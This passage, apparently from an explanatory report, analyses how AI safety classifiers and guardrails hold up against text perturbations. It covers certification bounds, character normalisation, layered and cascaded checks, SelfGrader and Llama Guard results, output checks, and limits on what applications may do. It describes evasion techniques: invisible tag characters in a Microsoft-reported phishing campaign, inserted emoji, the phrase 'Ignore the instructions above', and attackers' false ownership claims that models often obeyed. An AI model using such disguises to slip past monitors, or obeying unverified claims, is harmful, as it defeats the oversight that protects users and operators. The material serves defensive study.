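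They collected these vectors for 10,000 toxic texts, drew boxes around them, and calculated the lowest score anywhere in each box:

lowest score before conversion to a probability = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

Here lᵢ and uᵢ are the box's lower and upper limits for the i-th number in the vector, wᵢ is the weight the classifier gives that number, and b is a constant. Every set of boxes included points that the classifier would label harmless. Kezins and colleagues call these points "safety holes" but could not turn them back into text. A point in a box may not correspond to any real text, like (0, 0) in the synonym example. The classifiers therefore failed this strict test, but the result does not show that real toxic messages get past them.

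A second version described the toxic region with probability distributions instead of boxes. Its certified coverage was 90 percent for GPT-2, 80 percent for Llama and 55 percent for BERT. But neither version puts a limit on how far an invisible character or a new word can move a text's vector, so neither proves that a classifier resists small changes to the text.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) offers certificates for prompt-injection guardrails, but they only guarantee a limit on the average error rate, such as 10 percent, for messages like those in a sample. The guarantee doesn't cover messages that an attacker has altered to get past the guardrail, because these are no longer like the ones in the sample.

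Randomised deletion may also work poorly against prompt injections. With a 90 percent deletion rate, all four words of "Ignore the instructions above" disappear in 66 percent of runs. A classifier that labels empty texts as safe would then pass the attack by majority vote. An injected command may be a single sentence in a long document, and most runs would delete nearly all of it.

### A bound for unusual splits

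Steger and colleagues, whose training on varied splits appears in the previous section, also offer a theorem about how much a model's output can change when the same text is split into different tokens:

change in output ≤ √2 × ‖W‖ × (d/(d − 1))² × C₁C₂ × √k

Here k is the number of token changes, ‖W‖ measures how much the table of token vectors can magnify a difference, d is the length of each vector, and C₁ and C₂ depend on the weights in the rest of the model. Quadrupling k would double the bound.

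A bound smaller than the gap between the two highest label scores would certify the decision, but Steger and colleagues do not calculate the bound for any model. They assume a model with one layer, token vectors of limited size, and activation functions that never magnify differences. The theorem also covers only different ways of splitting the same text into tokens, so it does not apply to character injection or word substitution, which change the text.

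A more basic problem is that the proof assumes k changes affect only k positions in the token sequence. But splitting "lottery" into lot + tery moves every later token by one place, so a single split can change nearly every position. The final formula also omits a factor for text length that appears in the proof. And the formula does not show that training on varied splits lowers the bound, which would require measuring the weights after training. The experiments are much better evidence than the theorem that this training helps.

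### An exact guarantee for known characters

An attacker who alters every letter will exceed any of these limits on the number of edits. Putting an invisible character after each letter of "Ignore the instructions above" takes 26 insertions, far more than the six covered in the first example. Changing every word in a 230-word message takes 230 edits, and a certificate covering that many would leave the classifier with less than one word on average. Yet text with this many edits can keep its meaning, and language models often understand it, as Maddula found with invisible characters.

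For a known set of characters, normalisation can give a stronger guarantee. Suppose that a cleaner, N, deletes every invisible character on a list and replaces every listed homoglyph with its ordinary letter. If x′ differs from x only in those characters, both texts become identical after cleaning:

N(x′) = N(x), so f(N(x′)) = f(N(x))

The guarantee is exact, covers any number of changes, and holds for every text and every classifier without voting or retraining. But the cleaner must treat each character separately. If it keeps or deletes a character according to its neighbours, an inserted character could affect how it treats the rest of the text.

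This guarantee doesn't hold if an attacker uses even one unlisted character, but a developer could combine the two methods by cleaning the text before random deletion. Listed characters would then not count toward the certificate's edit limit, and the certificate would still cover a few unexpected edits.

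## What protects a system when its classifier is fooled?

A system is safer if some of its checks don't depend on how its classifier reads the text. For example, *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, Kochavi and Wolstencroft's 2026 report for Microsoft, describes a phishing campaign from early that year. The senders offered business loans and split words that email filters look for, such as "funding", by putting invisible characters inside them. The characters came from the tag block, a little-used part of Unicode that had become known as a place to hide instructions for language models, but these emails contained no hidden instructions.

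Microsoft wrote a search for tag characters to find prompt injections in email. It matched about 21,000 messages on February 8 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Daily volume peaked at 2.37 million on February 26, fell by about 80 percent by late March, and dropped sharply after May 15. The wider campaign started before the senders adopted these characters and continued after they stopped using them.

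An invisible character inside "funding" prevents an exact search from finding the word and can give a classifier unfamiliar tokens, unless a cleaner removes the character first. Microsoft explains this effect but doesn't compare the emails with copies that lacked the characters, so we can't tell how many filters the trick fooled.

Layers that did not depend on catching the tag characters flagged more than 99 percent of the messages. These layers checked the reputation of the sender, network address and links, whether the sender's domain was authentic, and whether the message imitated a known brand. Splitting a word does not affect these checks. Microsoft can also read a message with optical character recognition, which ignores invisible characters.

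The 99 percent figure refers to messages that Microsoft says its layers "flagged", without saying whether they blocked them. Those layers included machine-learning classifiers for spam and phishing, which may read the text, and Microsoft does not say how much each layer caught by itself.

The other signals also had weaknesses, because the senders used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service. The emails came from reputable network addresses, and their links went through the service's own domains. About 92 percent of the emails came from one block of addresses that also sends ordinary newsletters. An attacker can therefore target several layers at once, using a different trick for each.

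### When two layers miss the same attacks

Suppose that two layers each miss 10 percent of attacks, and the system blocks anything that either one flags. If their errors are independent, they jointly miss 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent. If they miss exactly the same attacks, they jointly miss 10 percent, and the second layer adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two miss rates m₁ and m₂ whose errors have correlation r:

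joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

With both miss rates at 10 percent, this becomes 0.01 + 0.09r.

| Correlation of errors | Attacks that both miss | Share of one layer's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Even a modest correlation of 0.25 between the layers' misses more than triples the rate at which both miss. Gorbett and colleagues measured about that much correlation between the answers of pairs of language models judging whether statements were true. The joint rate can also be below 1 percent if each layer is unusually good at catching what the other misses.

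A correlation measured on past attacks can be misleading because attackers change their methods. Suppose two text classifiers catch every ordinary attack but miss every attack that contains invisible characters, and 10 percent of attacks contain them. Together, the classifiers miss 10 percent of attacks. Replacing one with a sender check that misses 10 percent of each kind of attack lowers the joint miss rate to 1 percent. If attackers then put invisible characters in every attack, the classifier and the sender check will miss 10 percent, whereas the two text classifiers would miss them all.

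### Larger models as judges

A larger language model can correctly label texts that a small classifier mislabels, because it is often better at reassembling broken words and using context. However, it is slower and uses more computing power. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI describes an internal model that reasons about a written policy before labeling a text. In some product launches, this kind of reasoning took up to 16 percent of the total computing power.

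To save money, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which texts the larger model examines. This arrangement, called a cascade, blocks a text only if both stages flag it, so it misses any attack that either stage misses. If each stage independently misses 10 percent of attacks, the cascade misses 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent, compared with 1 percent when either stage can block a text. However, the cascade has far fewer false alarms. If each stage wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless texts, again independently, the cascade wrongly blocks 0.01 percent of them, compared with 1.99 percent when either stage can block a text.

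The larger model receives only the text that the small classifier flags, so if a perturbation fools the small classifier, the larger model never receives the text. The remedy is to make the small classifier very sensitive, since a false alarm at this stage only sends the text on for a second check. Anthropic's production system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to its second stage and refuses only 0.05 percent.

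OpenAI sometimes runs its reasoning model in the background so that users don't have to wait. In that case, the user may have seen part of the reply by the time the model intervenes.

A judge from another company may still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models' errors overlapped more when the models came from the same developer, but also when both were accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of automated judge were wrong in many of the same cases, so combining them in a cascade helped little.

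Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether pairing models from different families helps. With one type of probe, it lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The share ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so choosing accurate models mattered more than choosing unrelated ones. These models were checking facts, and two different tokenizers might matter more when the task is screening altered text.

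Using a different kind of evidence seems more promising. Anthropic combined an ordinary text classifier with a probe that measures the protected model's internal activity. The probe's and classifier's scores were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers. The combination stopped more jailbreaks than either did alone and also did better than the two ordinary classifiers together.

### Does SelfGrader resist inserted emoji?

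*SelfGrader*, from April 2026, describes a judge that is normally the same language model that it protects. A prompt asks the model to grade how malicious a request is, from 0 to 100, and includes example requests with their grades. The software ignores the grade that the model would write. Instead, it takes the probabilities that the model gives to the different numbers as its next token, keeps the 20 most probable, and calculates their average, M. It asks again how harmless the request is, which gives a second average, H, and combines the two:

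score = 0.5 × M + 0.5 × (100 − H)

SelfGrader blocks requests that score above 50. A request rated 70 for maliciousness and 20 for harmlessness scores 75. Both questions are necessary. Without the harmlessness question, SelfGrader blocked 29.26 percent of harmless requests, up from 1.91 percent.

The researchers tested whether inserted emoji, which cause token segmentation bias, let more jailbreaks through. They measured the pass guardrail rate, the share of jailbreak prompts that a guardrail allows, whether or not the language model then complies. The table gives the average rate over six collections of jailbreaks and the rate for the largest, which has 1,000 prompts that people had posted online. SelfDefend is another guardrail that uses a language model, but it relies on the model's written answer.

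| Guardrail | Six collections, no emoji | Six collections, emoji | Online prompts, no emoji | Online prompts, emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 70.05% | 90.48% | 56.20% | 62.40% |
| SelfDefend | 43.69% | 43.06% | 26.02% | 27.00% |
| SelfGrader | 2.51% | 2.18% | 1.30% | 9.10% |

On average, emoji made Llama Guard much worse and did not affect SelfGrader. The share of online prompts that got past SelfGrader rose sevenfold, but a fall from 11.75 percent to zero on a set of Bengali prompts offset this in the average, which weights collections of 100 and 1,000 prompts equally. If the emoji test used the same prompts as the main test, the total number that got past SelfGrader rose from 52 to 95 out of 2,215. That is still a small share, but the paper's statement that emoji cause no degradation is too strong.

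SelfDefend's pass rate hardly changed either, so the results also don't show that reading probabilities makes a judge resistant to emoji. More likely, both resist emoji because they use capable language models that can read the altered text.

When the protected model acts as its own judge, the judge and the recipient have the same tokenizer and the same reading ability, so a text that the judge can't decipher is probably useless to the attacker. However, the judge may also share the model's mistakes about what is harmful. SelfGrader also took 0.77 seconds per request, nearly as long as the 0.86 seconds the model needed to reply, and it works only where the operator can see the model's token probabilities.

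The same study includes a measured example of coinciding errors. With no guardrail, Llama 3 8B gave harmful replies to 78 of the 1,000 online prompts. Llama Guard let 562 of the prompts through. If its misses had been unrelated to the model's, about 44 harmful replies would have remained, but 61 did. By the formula above, the correlation between their errors is only about 0.13. Llama Guard mostly caught prompts that the language model would have refused anyway.

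Harmful replies also did not increase when more prompts got past the guardrail. With emoji, many more prompts got past Llama Guard, but the average share of prompts that got past it and then produced a harmful reply fell from 9.20 to 6.72 percent.

### Checking the reply

An output check can catch an attack whose disguise fooled the input classifier, because the language model often answers in ordinary words. But both checks fail if the reply contains the same disguise, which attackers can request. Some replies also cannot be understood without the request. Anthropic therefore replaced its separate input and output classifiers with one that judges the reply together with the request.

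In tests by people trying to break the system, the original pair of classifiers had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts. The single classifier had two in 226,000, about half the rate. At the pair's rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four failures, so the difference could be due to chance. The single classifier needed 50 percent more computing power than the pair, but the later system with a probe needed only 3.5 percent as much as the pair.

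Disguising a model's replies also makes them less useful to the attacker. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent under one attack and to 49 percent under the other. A future attack might reduce accuracy less.

How well an output check protects a system depends on the classifier that performs it. *SelfGrader* reports that when Llama Guard checked replies instead of requests, an average of 8.79 percent of jailbreaks succeeded, compared with 9.98 percent with no guardrail.

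### Alerts on unusual characters

The changes that disguise an attack can also reveal it. Few ordinary emails contain tag characters, so their presence is a useful warning even if the classifier cannot interpret the words around them. Checking for them takes almost no compute, but the check has to run on the original text because cleaning would remove the characters.

The main drawback of searching for tag characters is false alarms. The first version of Microsoft's search kept flagging messages with the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, because Unicode builds those emoji from tag characters. After Microsoft excluded them, most of the remaining matches came from email-security systems, mailbox providers and researchers. Most matches were harmless before the campaign began, but about 96 percent of those during the campaign fitted its pattern. The same alert can therefore be much more reliable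 during an attack than before it, so a sudden rise in matches is more informative than a single match.

The alert doesn't detect word substitution or misspellings in ordinary letters, so it can't catch those attacks when the classifier misses them. It also stopped matching most of the loan campaign once the senders stopped using tag characters. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that it treats heavy use of invisible characters as suspicious and that its filters give the same verdict with or without them. An operator needs both measures because the attacker can drop the characters at any time.

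### Limiting what the application can do

If every check on the text fails, the damage depends on what the application can do. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises that no product can fully prevent prompt injection. It recommends using ordinary code to limit the system's actions, as well as trying to keep malicious text out. A rule that an email assistant can send messages only to existing contacts applies however an attacker spells an instruction.

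The NCSC also recommends the principle of least privilege, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. A language model should have no more access than the people or organisations it is dealing with. While summarising a stranger's email, for example, an assistant should not be able to open files that the stranger couldn't.

These limits fail for different reasons than a text classifier does, such as a badly written rule or a permission that someone forgot to remove. They don't stop a reply from containing harmful information, and they make the application less useful. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, isolating its programming assistant from the rest of the computer is safe but takes a lot of upkeep, because someone has to configure each new capability.

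The alternative is to ask a person before each risky action, but people soon stop paying attention. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But in an Anthropic study described on the website Hyrax, people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, while a classifier stopped 937, or 89 percent. People stopped about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

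If people and the classifier made errors independently, using both would reduce the share of missed commands only from 11 to 9.5 percent. Approval should work better if the application asks for it rarely, for actions like payments or deleting files. Even then, a perturbation can fool the person as well as the classifier. Someone who approves a payment to a web address with one Cyrillic letter sees nothing wrong, so the approval request should mark unusual characters.

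### What attackers were found to type

Many attackers may not need perturbations. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, a security research group, published an analysis of prompts that attackers had typed into AI tools. Talos found no "sophisticated encoding" in them. The attackers more often claimed to own the target system, or to be taking part in a hacking competition or a programme that pays for reports of security flaws. These claims often worked, though some models asked for proof or refused.

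The logs that Talos collected are not a representative sample. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) explains that Talos found files attackers had exposed online by mistake, so careless attackers are probably over-represented. People who use AI to write code probably are too, because programming assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor leave logs of prompts on the computers that run them. Talos does not say how many logs it collected. The attackers were also trying to persuade the models themselves, so the logs are weak evidence of how often people try to evade a separate classifier.

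One group in the sample did use something close to word substitution. It used neutral verbs instead of openly malicious ones in its instructions to AI agents, and divided the work so that no agent received the whole plan. Talos found little or no sign that the models objected.

The phishing campaign Microsoft described shows that some attackers do use character injection on a large scale, so the two findings probably reflect different obstacles. The phishing senders had to get past filters that look for particular words, while a plain lie was often enough for the attackers in Talos's logs. Even a classifier that interprets "this is my own server" correctly cannot determine from the text whether it is true. The system has to check ownership some other way or restrict what the user can do without proof.
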